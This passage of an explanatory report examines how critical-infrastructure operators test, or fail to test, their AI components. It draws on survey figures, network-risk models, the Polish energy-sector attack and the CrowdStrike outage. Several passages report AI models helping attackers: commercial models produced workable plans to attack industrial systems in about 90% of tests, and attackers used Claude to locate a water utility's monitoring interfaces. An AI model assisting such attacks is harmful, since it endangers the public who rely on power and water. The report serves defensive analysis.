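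Hospitals that use generative AI rely more heavily on suppliers. Among them, 61% used tools from the maker of their record system, and 85% used tools from another outside developer. Only 29% reported developing any themselves, and Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing instructions for them.

Richwine and colleagues give no figures on testing, but they found that the average hospital with AI used it for nine of the 16 purposes on the questionnaire, so there would be a lot to test. The most common purpose was turning recorded conversations between doctors and patients into notes, which 73% of all hospitals did. About a third had a chatbot for patients, which gives outsiders an easy way to attempt prompt injection.

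The 2024 survey indirectly shows how careful the early users of generative AI were. In Everson and colleagues' data, 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models already used generative AI, and 19% planned to within a year. Among hospitals that did all three checks, 40% used it and another 40% planned to, so careful hospitals weren't avoiding the technology. In the same data, about 23% of hospitals that used both predictive and generative AI did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models. These hospitals may have tested their generative tools better, but that seems unlikely.

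### Accuracy tests are not security tests

None of the three hospital checks is a security test. A hospital could do all three on every model without deliberately altering an input, looking for poisoned training data or planting a hidden instruction in a document. Monitoring might reveal an attack that made the model's warnings worse, but probably only after it had affected patients.

The figures don't set an upper limit on security testing either, because a hospital may hire specialists to break into a supplier's product without ever measuring how well it predicts sepsis. Fewer hospitals probably test security than accuracy, since security tests need rarer skills and staff can test accuracy with records they already have. But this is a guess, and no national hospital survey appears to have covered it.

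### Security checks across all industries

The World Economic Forum surveyed organisations of many kinds for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). The share with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in the 2026 one. In the 2026 survey, 40% of organisations reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them only once, and roughly a third had no process.

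More than a third of the organisations that assess their tools do so only once. A single assessment may be adequate for a model that never changes, but not for an online service, which can change after it is assessed.

The 27-point rise in a year is large compared with the 8-point rise, over a similar period, in the share of hospitals that checked all or most models for accuracy. Security teams may have moved that fast, given that 87% of the Forum's respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The respondents may also have differed between the two years. In addition, a one-page questionnaire for the supplier would count as a process just as much as a month of attack tests would. The figure is therefore good evidence that organisations now think about the security of their AI tools, but much weaker evidence that they test them.

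The Forum breaks the result down by how resilient organisations consider themselves, not by sector or size. Of those that rated themselves highly resilient to cyberattacks, 71% regularly reviewed the security of their AI tools, compared with 20% of those that rated their resilience as insufficient. The comparison is partly circular, since an organisation that reviews its AI tools has a reason to rate itself highly. It still suggests that practices vary widely among the organisations behind the 64% average.

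The weaker organisations may tend to be small or public. Small organisations were twice as likely as large ones to call their resilience insufficient, and 23% of public-sector bodies did so, against 11% of private companies. Public bodies run many water works and hospitals, so infrastructure may be worse off than the 64% implies. But operators of large power grids are big organisations with experience in security. The survey doesn't show which effect is stronger.

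The Forum's figures on suppliers show a similar drop from basic to demanding checks. Most organisations evaluate their suppliers' security (66%) and involve their security staff in purchasing (65%). Only 33% have comprehensively mapped the companies they depend on, and 27% rehearse incidents or recovery with them. Organisations without such a map may not know which of their systems would stop if a supplier's AI service went down.

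The Forum also asked organisations with industrial sites about operational technology. Of these, 32% monitored it with dedicated security tools, 20% had a dedicated security team for it, and 16% reported its security problems to their boards. These organisations include factories as well as infrastructure operators, and the questions weren't about AI. But an operator that doesn't monitor its control network would have trouble noticing an attack on a model running on it.

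### Finance

Financial firms have tested their models for decades, because a bad credit or trading model loses money directly. Chang and colleagues describe the sector's best practice as three lines of defence, in which each model is checked by the staff who use it, a separate risk team and internal auditors. This describes what firms should do, and doesn't show how many test their AI against attacks.

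The best-known public figures are about reliance on suppliers. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, found that third parties supplied about a third of firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. About 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the lack of full understanding largely to third-party models.

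This figure can't be compared directly with the hospital figures, because the regulators counted uses of AI, while the hospital survey counted hospitals that used any outside model. If every bank had 30 uses of AI and bought ten of them from suppliers, the regulators' method would give 33% and the hospital method 100%. The figures therefore don't show whether British banks depend on suppliers less than American hospitals do.

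### Energy, water, transport and telecoms

A few electricity operators, such as PJM and Hydro-Québec, have given detailed accounts of their practices, but there appears to be no public count of how many operators test their AI. These two are probably more careful than most, since both had staff who could develop their own models and were willing to discuss their experience. Idaho National Laboratory describes small utilities that accept a supplier's model unchanged, but this is expert judgement that no survey has yet tested.

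The World Economic Forum reports that, among energy organisations using AI for cybersecurity, 69% use it to detect intrusions and unusual behaviour. The Forum doesn't report how many of them have tried to fool their own detectors, as researchers did on the Singapore test bed.

There is plenty of laboratory evidence on attacks in the water sector, but almost no evidence of what water works do about them. The Forum groups transport with manufacturing and supply chains, so a figure for that group could come mostly from factories and be a poor guide to railways or airports. Telecoms companies appear on the list of organisations whose files turned up after the LiteLLM attack, which is evidence that they were exposed through software but doesn't show whether they test their models.

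Nobody can rank the sectors by how well they check AI components, because the available figures measure different things. The figure for hospitals (71%) is about accurate predictions, while the figure for industry in general (64%) is about having a security process. Sectors without figures aren't necessarily the worst, since operators may keep their test results private.

| Sector | Measure | Date | Value | Main weakness |
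|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals | Checked all or most predictive models for accuracy | 2024 | 71% of users | Self-reported; 51% response; not a security test |
| US hospitals | Checked all or most predictive models for bias | 2024 | 57% of users | As above; 21% didn't know |
| US hospitals | Monitored or re-evaluated all or most models after installation | 2024 | 58% of users | No standard for how often or how well |
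| US hospitals | Use generative AI from a developer other than their record-system maker | 2025 | 85% of generative AI users | Measures reliance on suppliers, not testing |
| All industries | Have a process to assess AI tools' security before deployment | 2026 survey | 64% | Not specific to infrastructure; a questionnaire may count |
| UK finance | AI uses supplied by third parties | 2024 | About a third | Counts uses, not firms; doesn't measure testing |
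| Energy | Test AI components for security | None | No public figure found | Only accounts from a few operators |
| Water | Test AI components for security | None | No public figure found | Laboratory experiments, not operators' practice |
| Transport | Test AI components for security | None | No public figure found | The Forum groups it with manufacturing |
| Telecoms | Test AI components for security | None | No public figure found | Evidence of software exposure only |

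## Is an interconnected network only as secure as its weakest component?

Operators exchange power, data and remote access, so one that never checks its AI components can endanger careful operators as well as its own customers. People often say that a network is only as secure as its weakest component. That is true by definition of a weakest-link system, but power grids and groups of hospitals are weakest-link systems only in some respects.

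### Lowest effort, total effort and highest effort

The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways in which people's separate efforts can combine into something they all share. If *xᵢ* is the effort that operator *i* puts into security and *X* is the security of the whole network, the three forms are:

$$X=\min_i x_i \qquad\qquad X=\sum_i x_i \qquad\qquad X=\max_i x_i$$

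Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies three models of shared effort to computer systems and explains them with city walls. If attackers can climb over a wall at its lowest point, the city's safety depends on whoever puts in the least effort. If the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, the total effort matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

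Infrastructure has examples of all three:

- **Lowest effort.** Twenty water companies share a network for remote maintenance, and anyone who logs in can reach every company's pumps. An intruder needs only one bad password, and the other 19 companies' good passwords don't help.
- **Total effort.** Utilities on a connected grid each keep some generation in reserve. If a large power station fails, all the reserves count, and one utility's extra 50 megawatts can make up for another's missing 50.
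- **Highest effort.** Twenty operators use the same language model. One of them tests it thoroughly, finds that it misstates voltage limits and warns the others. All 20 benefit from the best test, and 19 weaker tests that missed the problem add nothing.

Varian points out that many systems mix these forms. All three could apply when 20 utilities buy a demand forecaster from one supplier. An intruder may get in through the worst-protected utility, the most careful utility's testing may find the flaw that the intruder needs, and the utilities' combined reserves determine whether a bad forecast leads to a blackout. The phrase "only as secure as its weakest component" describes the break-in but not the testing or the reserves.

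### Twenty connected operators

Even for break-ins, the claim is only approximately true. Suppose a breach of any one of 20 operators exposes all of them. Nineteen operators each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and one careless operator has a 20% chance. If breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$R = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{20}(1-p_i) = 1-0.99^{19}\times 0.80 \approx 33.9\%$$

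| Change | Network risk |
|---|---|
| None | 33.9% |
| The weak operator improves to 1% | 18.2% |
| The other 19 halve their risk to 0.5% | 27.3% |
| The weak operator becomes perfectly secure | 17.4% |
| The other 19 become perfectly secure | 20.0% |

The network's risk is much higher than the weak operator's 20% because the 19 small risks together come to 17.4%, almost as much as the one large risk. The network is therefore less secure than its weakest operator, although that operator adds more to the risk than any other.

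Improving the weak operator is also likely to be the best use of money, because it takes one project instead of 19. Bringing that operator's risk down to 1% lowers the network risk by almost 16 percentage points, while halving the risk at one of the good operators lowers it by about a third of a point.

In a larger network, the good operators matter more. With 99 operators at 1% risk and one at 20%, the network risk is 70.4%. Improving the weak operator to 1% lowers the network risk to 63.4%, but halving the risk at the other 99 lowers it to 51.3%. The two measures are about equally effective in a network of 43 operators. A regulator responsible for hundreds of small water works therefore can't rely on finding and fixing the weakest one.

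The same arithmetic applies to the components within a single operator. A utility with one neglected chatbot and 19 decently secured systems on an open internal network is in much the same position as the 20 operators.

The calculation assumes that breaches are independent, which is often unrealistic. If the 19 good operators all ran the same software, and a breach hit either all of them or none, they would count as a single 1% risk and the network risk would be 20.8%. Shared software therefore makes it less likely that at least one operator has a breach, but much more likely that many have one at the same time.

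### How operators depend on one another

A breach or failure can affect other operators through several kinds of connection. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, set out a classification that Penn State World Campus still uses to teach the subject. It has four kinds of interdependence:

- *Physical*: each infrastructure needs something the other produces or delivers. A coal-fired power station needs coal from the railway, and the railway needs electricity.
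- *Cyber*: an infrastructure depends on information that arrives over a network, such as the readings and commands of a control system.
- *Geographic*: a local event can damage several infrastructures because they are close together. A fire on a bridge can cut both the power line and the fibre-optic cable slung under it.
- *Logical*: the link works in some other way, often through human decisions. Cheap petrol, for example, encourages holiday traffic and causes congestion.

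AI components mostly add cyber interdependence. If a utility's forecast feeds a neighbour's outage planning, an attacker who corrupts the forecast can mislead the neighbour without entering its network. AI can also add logical interdependence. If hundreds of factories used the same electricity-price forecast to decide when to run their machines, a false forecast could make them all start in the same hour and suddenly raise demand on the grid, even though the factories had sent nothing to each other.

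A power line and a cable that hang from the same bridge can fail together, even though neither depends on the other. Operators that use the same supplier's AI model can also fail together, even if they are hundreds of kilometres apart, because they all depend on that model.

### The cascade model

Mutual dependence can make a failure spread back and forth between two networks. Power stations need a communication network to control them, and the computers in that network need electricity. The physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a simple model of two such networks. Each power station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same station. A cascade then runs as follows:

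1. A random share of the power stations fails, and their computers fail with them.
2. Some of the remaining stations have now lost their connection to the main body of the grid. The model treats them as failed too, along with their computers.
3. This cuts other computers off from the main body of the communication network. They also fail, and so do their power stations.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more nodes fail.

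The researchers calculated how large a share *p* of the nodes must survive the initial failure for a main body to remain. For networks with random links and an average of *k* links per node, the critical shares are

$$p_c=\frac{1}{k}\ \text{ for one network alone,}\qquad p_c\approx\frac{2.4554}{k}\ \text{ for two dependent networks.}$$

A single network with four links per node breaks up after losing 75% of its nodes, while two such networks that depend on each other break up after losing only 39%. The pair also fails more suddenly. A single network's largest connected part shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair still has about 31% of its nodes working at the critical point and practically none just beyond it, so operators would get little warning.

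The model also reverses a familiar result about hubs, which are nodes with many links. A single network with a few hubs withstands random failures well because most failures hit minor nodes. In the dependent pair, a hub can rely on a minor node in the other network and fail with it. An AI data centre that serves dozens of utilities would be vulnerable in this way if it drew power from one local substation and had no backup.

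Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) use the model to illustrate the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. They used a real map of the Italian grid but assumed that each communication server got its power from the nearest station. In their example, one power station fails and four servers lose power. Three more servers lose their connections, which shuts down further stations, and eventually more than half of the system fails. Investigators traced the actual blackout to power lines that carried imports from Switzerland. One line discharged to a tree, others overloaded, and Italy lost its connection to the rest of the European grid.

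### Backups, distance and real power flows

The most obvious problem with the model is that many real nodes have a backup. Havlin and colleagues cite servers with emergency power, which keep working when the local power station fails. *Interdependent networks* (2010) shows that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline.

Havlin and colleagues describe two pairs of networks with an average of 2.5 links per node. In the first pair, 70% of the nodes in one network and 60% in the other depended on a partner node, and the pair collapsed abruptly after losing about 25% of its nodes. In the second, the shares were 20% and 75%, and the pair declined smoothly, lasting until it had lost about 40% of its nodes. Backup power at some sites therefore helps the whole network as well as those sites.

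This reassuring result may not apply to physical infrastructure, because any node in the random networks can link directly to any other, while most power lines and water pipes run between neighbouring places. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models two square grids of 16 million nodes each, in which nodes link only to their neighbours. If even a small share of the nodes depends on the other grid, the collapse is abrupt. A single grid falls apart after losing about 41% of its nodes, but a pair in which every node depends on the other grid falls apart after losing about 17%. Real power grids are somewhere between the two kinds of network, with mostly local links and a few long-distance lines.

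These models also treat a power station as working if it is connected to the main body of the grid, which isn't how real grids behave. In a real grid, power divides among the lines according to their electrical properties. When one line fails, its power immediately moves to others and may overload a line far away, so the grid can fail while everything still looks connected. A cut-off area can also keep its power if its own generation matches its demand, as one of the four islands did in the restoration that Chao and colleagues simulated. Buldyrev and colleagues' model would count at least three of those islands as failed.

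Failures can appear to spread much less when a model calculates the flows through the networks. In 120,000 simulated line failures on power and water networks modelled on Phoenix, Arizona, 89% caused no outage at a substation or in the water system, and in 96% no power failure led to a water outage. These results are more encouraging about accidents than about attacks, because an attacker would try to cause one of the rare failures that spread.

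The cascade model's thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how many failures a national grid could survive. The model is more useful for identifying pairs of systems that depend on each other and have no backup. AI is creating more such pairs. Pendleton and colleagues note that infrastructure increasingly depends on AI, while AI depends on power, water and telecommunications. After a blackout, a grid operator might need its demand forecaster to plan the restoration, while the data centre that runs the forecaster needs power from the grid. Generators would keep the data centre running until their fuel ran out, but the operator could use the forecaster only if the communication lines between them also stayed up.

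### What has to be true for one weak component to endanger everyone

One operator's weak component endangers the whole network only if attackers can find it and use it to reach other operators, and nothing contains the damage along the way.

#### Finding the weak point

In the example with 20 operators, an attacker who has time for only one attempt and knows which operator is careless succeeds 20% of the time. One who picks at random succeeds about 2% of the time. Keeping the careless operator's identity hidden gives the network some protection, but only against attackers who don't investigate first. An attacker who tries all 20 has the full 33.9% chance of success.

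Attackers have long been able to search the internet for exposed devices, and language models may now help them plan attacks on those devices. In October 2026, the security company Frenos reported testing this with 10 models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The 16,980 tests included 2,520 requests for a complete plan to attack an industrial system, such as a water treatment plant or a local power network. Three leading commercial models produced a workable plan in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among models with downloadable weights, the best non-American one did so in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

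The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Frenos gave the models information about the systems and used simulated environments, so the models had much less to find out than a real attacker would. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have, so an attacker following them would have got stuck. Frenos says the study doesn't show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. Frenos is also a security company, so it benefits when operators worry about such attacks. The study is reasonable evidence that good models can help someone who already has a plant's details, but weak evidence that they can discover which of 20 operators is the careless one.

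Finding a possible way into a network doesn't always let attackers reach its controls. Yeni Şafak reports that attackers who targeted a Mexican water utility in January used Anthropic's Claude to identify monitoring interfaces, but then failed to get into the operational controls, so the utility was safe.

#### Spreading from it

A breach can spread access, false information or physical effects, each through a different kind of connection. An intruder who steals an AI assistant's passwords can get into whatever the assistant can open, as happened to Drift's customers. An intruder who corrupts a forecast spreads false information to everyone who uses it, but doesn't gain access to any new systems. If the forecast leads to a power cut, the local water works can lose power even if its computers have no connection to the power company's.

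Thapa and colleagues argue that AI lets failures spread through shared software, common models, synchronised automation and dependence on the same data, none of which appears on a map of pipes and power lines. An operator that wants to know whether a neighbour's weak component could hurt it has to trace all of these connections, which is hard when suppliers don't reveal what their products contain.

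#### Getting past whatever contains it

Suppose the 20 operators put barriers between their networks that stop nine breaches in ten from spreading. No operator is any harder to break into, and the careless one still has a 20% chance of a breach. But the chance of a breach that reaches the whole network falls from 33.9% to

$$1-0.999^{19}\times 0.98\approx 3.8\%$$

This is a far bigger improvement than making the careless operator as good as the rest. The figure of nine in ten is an assumption, and the effectiveness of real barriers is hard to estimate in advance. But the calculation shows why the weakest-component claim is too pessimistic about networks that divide their systems into segments and keep a fallback.

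### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to sabotage energy sites across Poland during cold weather and snowstorms. CERT Polska, the Polish team that investigates such incidents, published two reports. The first, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The second, *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, adds a smaller heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents.

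Neither account mentions an AI component among the targets. The only sign of AI is that the investigators think a language model wrote part of the script that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The attack therefore tests the claim that a network is only as secure as its weakest component, but it doesn't show how well anyone secures AI.

The smaller plant is the best evidence for the claim, because the attackers reached it through a wind farm. The company that runs the local power network had given both sites mobile data connections on a private network, so that it could monitor and control their equipment. The attackers used that network to get from one site to the other:

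| Step | Weakness that allowed it |
|---|---|
| From the internet to the wind farm's firewall | Remote login needed only a password |
| From the firewall to the farm's mobile router | The compromised firewall could reach the router's administration page |
| From the router to a controller at the heat and power plant | The private network let any device contact any other |
| Control of that controller | Its administration page still had the default password |
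| From the controller to the plant's machinery | It could reach both the supervisory system and the industrial equipment |

The attackers began scanning the private network on 18 December and spent about a week exploring the plant's systems. On the 29th they stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Plant staff initially thought a contractor had made a mistake during maintenance. They reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from saved copies while the attackers were still in the network. No customers lost heat or electricity.

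CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to enter a control network through a private mobile network. The attackers tried to log in to the plant's own firewall and failed. The plant was exposed because it trusted a network it didn't control, and that network trusted every wind farm. CERT Polska surveyed organisations with similar networks and found that the same setting is common in Poland. It believes this is true abroad too.

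The first two conditions held, because the attackers found weak points by scanning and their access spread from one company to another. But they had to exploit all five weaknesses, one after another. Multi-factor login at the farm, isolation between devices on the private network, or a changed password at the plant would probably have blocked this route.

The city walls help to explain why. Along one route, the barriers work like several walls, so the strongest barrier decides whether the attacker gets through. The attacker can also choose among routes, so the least protected route decides how secure the target is. In simplified form:

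$$S=\min_{\text{routes}}\ \Big(\max_{\text{barriers on the route}} s\Big)$$

A single weak component is harmless if every route through it to the target also has a strong barrier. An operator that can't fix an old controller can therefore still protect the network by putting a strong barrier in front of it.

#### What stopped it going further

The attackers damaged equipment at the wind and solar farms, which cut the power network's operators off from the farms but didn't stop them generating. According to CERT Polska, even losing all 30 farms wouldn't have destabilised the Polish power system at the time. The grid was secure against that loss because the farms produced only a small part of its total generation.

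The report describes several other things that limited the damage. Polish network operators usually require farms to communicate with the operators' control systems over simple serial links, which makes those systems harder to attack from a farm. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers had stolen powerful accounts and spent months inside the network. Their file-destroying program started on more than 100 machines, but security software blocked it when it began to alter decoy files. At some farms, the control-room computers had an administrator password that the attackers didn't know, and those computers escaped damage.

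The weakest sites didn't determine the security of the whole grid in this attack, because the third condition wasn't met. But one good outcome doesn't prove that the grid is safe. CERT Polska says the attackers' access created a risk of disrupted generation at the farms. A similar attack on larger power stations, or during a shortage, might have gone much worse.

The attack also shows that sites can fail together without infecting one another. The 30 farms failed on the same day because they had similar equipment, often with default passwords, and CERT Polska says it is common in the industry to reuse the same accounts at many sites. The attackers could repeat what worked, and they had automated at least part of the attack.

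### When many operators use the same model

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at once because they share a component, even if they aren't connected to each other. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised AI supply chain can create this risk among otherwise independent organisations.

If 20 operators use the same model, and it has a 1% chance of a flaw that disables it, there is a 1% chance that all 20 fail together, and otherwise none do. If they use 20 independent models with the same 1% chance each, there is an 18.2% chance that at least one operator fails, but the chance that all 20 fail is 10⁻⁴⁰.

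In both cases, an average of 0.2 operators fail, but the cases differ in whether the failures happen together. This matters most when operators help one another. For example, 20 utilities might each have 1,000 megawatts of demand and 50 megawatts in reserve. If one utility's forecast is 100 megawatts too low, it can use its own reserve and borrow the other 50 megawatts from its neighbours. If all 20 forecasts are 100 megawatts too low on the same evening, the region needs 2,000 megawatts more than forecast and has only 1,000 in reserve, so operators have to disconnect some customers.

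So the choice between one model and many depends on how many failures the region can cope with at once:

| Failures the region can cope with | Chance of exceeding that, 20 independent models | Chance of exceeding that, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.004% | 1% |

In the weakest-link case, where a single failure is enough to cause serious harm, the shared model is much safer because every extra model gives attackers another way in. Independent models are much safer if neighbours can cover for two or three failures. Barriers within the network and mutual aid therefore make a variety of models more valuable, and a poorly divided network may be better off with one good model.

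#### How concentrated are the suppliers?

Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 that much of daily life depends on a handful of large cloud companies, and they see several large cloud outages as confirmation. They now have similar concerns about AI, since private investment in it is also going to a few companies. The American hospital survey supports their concern. Four in five hospitals with predictive AI use models from the maker of their record system, so a mistake by a leading maker could affect many hospitals at once.

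Those hospitals may not all run the same model. They may have different versions, switch on different features or set different alarm thresholds. But operators with different suppliers may be less independent than they think, because two products can call the same online language model, use the same open-source library, such as LiteLLM, or run in the same data centre. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many infrastructure operators depend on each model, so it is unclear how close the real situation is to the 20 operators with one model.

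#### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known common-mode failure of recent years came from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for intruders. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

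CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers couldn't restart to receive the corrected file, so staff had to repair them one at a time, which took some organisations days. CrowdStrike later found that the update relied on 21 input values when the program supplied only 20. The company's checks had missed the mismatch, and it had sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

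The failure involved no attacker, and it hit organisations that had taken the precaution of buying a leading security product, while those without it kept working. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon so that others would discover any problems first. They received the faulty file anyway, because that setting didn't apply to this type of update. An operator that uses an online AI model can be in the same position if its supplier changes filters or hidden instructions without changing the version number.

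A flaw in a shared AI model might do less damage than CrowdStrike's update, which left computers unable to start, because many AI components only advise people, who can go back to the manual or the old forecast. But an AI flaw could also last much longer, because a crashed computer is obvious, while a forecast that is 3% too low looks like the effect of unusual weather. Each of 20 utilities might investigate its own small error for weeks before anybody realised that they all had the same one.

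#### One well-tested model or several less tested ones?

A shared model lets operators pool their testing budgets. Suppose a region has 20 utilities and can cope with two of them failing but not three. If each utility tests its own model and is left with a 2% chance of a disabling flaw, the chance that three or more fail is 0.7%. If joint testing gets the chance of such a flaw in a shared model down to 0.1%, the shared model is safer, even though its failures hit everyone. But if joint testing only gets it down to 1%, the separate models are slightly safer. Which option is safer therefore depends on how much testing improves with more money, and there is no good public evidence on that for infrastructure AI.

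Deliberate attacks on a model probably become more likely when more operators use it, although accidental flaws don't. An attack on a model that serves one water works is worth little effort, but a hostile state could reasonably spend years on an attack that works on 20 grids. The 1% figure for the shared model would then be too low, even if accidental flaws were rarer in that model than in any other.

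Operators could also share a few models instead of using one or 20. If four models each served five operators and each had a 1% chance of a disabling flaw, the chance that more than five operators would fail together would be about 0.06%, compared with 1% for one shared model. Five operators would still share the cost of testing each model. This seems a sensible compromise for a region that can cope with five failures, provided that the four models don't come from the same developer or run in the same data centre.

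## Why do some operators leave AI components unchecked?

Most operators that skip checks probably know that attackers can target AI, so ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to explain much of the lack of testing. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey about AI in industrial cybersecurity. About 64% of respondents called attacks on AI systems or operational data a top risk or a priority they were starting to address. Just over a third had controls to protect AI tools from manipulation, but only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. The survey's sponsors sell security products, and many respondents were still planning or piloting AI, so some had little to test.

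### Too few people, and nobody in charge

In June 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for people from government, research and five infrastructure sectors. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) reports that participants repeatedly raised the gap in resources between large and small providers. Small providers have less money and less usable data, and they struggle to hire people with AI and security skills because other employers pay more.

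An operator's size affects whether it checks its AI components, because testing costs a small operator as much as a large one. A demand forecaster needs about 300 test days whether it serves a region or a town. If a specialist costs $150,000 a year, that is 15 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers and $50 per customer for a water works with 3,000.

The workshop is early evidence, and fairly weak because it only collected participants' impressions. Participants also expected the best-funded organisations to adopt most of the AI, which would have limited the problem because other operators would have had little AI to check. But by 2024 more than a third of independent US hospitals were using predictive models, and most of those hospitals hadn't reported checking most of their models.

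Larger organisations struggle too. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* describes a September 2026 survey of 400 security managers at British and American companies with more than 500 staff. Of the managers, 39% said their company was adopting AI faster than they could put rules and safeguards around it.

An operator with the right people may also fail to test its AI components because nobody has been assigned the job. One workshop participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives pass around. Crichton and colleagues found that organisations most often share the responsibility or add it to an existing officer's duties, typically the chief data officer's. A system that nobody is assigned to maintain can end up abandoned even at a large grid operator, as PJM's interchange forecast did.

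Many operators also have what Crichton and colleagues call a "compliance culture". Their rules usually set yes-or-no tests, such as whether a password meets the required length. A forecasting model that is right on 99% of days doesn't fit such a test, so somebody has to decide whether 99% is enough. If no rule requires that decision, staff can pass every audit without making it.

### Nowhere to test, and pressure to start

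OT staff get few chances to test on live systems. Crichton and colleagues add that thoroughly testing AI that controls physical equipment may be too expensive or technically impossible. Small utilities often run old or custom-built equipment that produces little digital data. They can't simply rely on another utility's results, because a model that works on one pump may fail on an identical pump with different settings.

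A small water utility might pay $40,000 a year for a pump-control model and find that a realistic test copy of its plant would cost $400,000. It can then test the model on live pumps, do without it, or trust the supplier, which is the cheapest option as long as nothing goes wrong.

Managers are also in a hurry, according to Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Lee writes that pressure from boards, executives and investors to adopt AI leaves less time for testing and reduces scrutiny of new suppliers. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he argues that operators would adopt the same products more slowly if they weren't called "AI". This is one executive's impression of the market, but managers do have an incentive to hurry, because they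 can show the savings from a model in this year's budget and can't show a failure that testing prevented.

### AI that nobody decided to adopt

Operators usually review a product when they buy it, so they may not review a model added in a later update. The technician who installs the update wants the security fixes quickly, and the release notes may mention only "improved fault prediction". Fully testing every update would catch the new model but leave known security holes open for longer.

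Suppliers adding AI without clearly telling customers is a plausible cause, but there appears to be no public count of how often this happens. In the Nozomi Networks-sponsored survey, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety or continuity. The rest would have trouble noticing that an update had added such a decision.

Shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, goes unchecked for a similar reason. In September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that it was likely to persist because staff adopt new services faster than organisations can assess them and offer approved alternatives (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*).

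Slow checks can push staff towards unchecked tools, because an engineer who needs to fix a fault may not wait for a review. If employees ask for five new tools a month and the security team can review only two, 36 requests will be waiting after a year.

Estimates of how many people use unapproved tools differ widely:

- The NCSC cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, more than half said they did so every week.
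- Thomson Reuters found in a 2026 survey that 34% of professionals admitted to using tools their organisation had not sanctioned.
- DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* cites a Nuffield Trust study from December 2025, in which 28% of the British family doctors surveyed used AI in their clinical work and 11% used public tools.

The surveys asked different people different questions, and a doctor who uses a public tool may have permission. None covers control rooms, where staff may be more careful or have no internet access. The surveys make it likely that most large operators have some shadow AI, but not that it has reached the equipment.

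Organisations may approve an AI tool without checking it. In a survey described by LBC, nearly half of the security managers said AI had exposed sensitive information at their organisation, and 77% of those said an approved tool was involved. More than a third had written rules about what staff must not put into prompts, but no technical measures to enforce them. BlackFog, the cybersecurity firm that commissioned the survey, has an interest in the problem, but the results still suggest that relying on a list of approved tools is risky.

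Agents are even harder to track because they act through their own accounts. In the same survey, 56% of respondents said agents fell outside their organisation's existing controls. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that three-quarters of organisations in another survey weren't fully overseeing the accounts that agents and other AI tools use.

### What buyers can't see, suppliers needn't provide

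Suppose operators would pay $120,000 for a well-tested forecaster and $80,000 for an untested one, but can't tell them apart. If half the products on sale are well tested, a buyer will offer about $100,000 for either. A supplier that spends $110,000 building and testing its forecaster loses money at that price, so it stops testing or leaves the market. Buyers eventually learn that the remaining products are untested and offer only $80,000. Nobody sells a tested forecaster, although operators would have paid more for it than it cost to make.

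Reputation corrects this in many markets, because customers discover bad products by using them. It works less well for AI security, because a forecasting model with a backdoor can perform well for years, and its good record will attract more customers.

A supplier can try to prove its quality with a test report or a warranty. But an operator needs some expertise to judge whether the tests were hard enough, and the operators that most need the report are the least likely to have that expertise. Dragos advises operators to ask AI suppliers for warranties covering their data, their access to the software and continued service if the supplier goes bankrupt or changes owner, but a small operator can do little if the supplier refuses.

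A small operator has little power to demand an audit because its contract may be worth less than the audit would cost the supplier. If an audit costs a supplier $30,000 in staff time, the supplier has little reason to allow one for a customer that pays $20,000 a year, but it will probably agree for a customer that pays $2 million. Idaho National Laboratory's account of small utilities that can't get a product changed is consistent with this, though nobody appears to have published figures on how often suppliers refuse audits or requests for test evidence.

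Small operators also have little influence over industry standards, which could otherwise require the evidence on their behalf. Crichton and colleagues warn that standards written without small operators' input may require more than they can afford.

### The neighbour's decision

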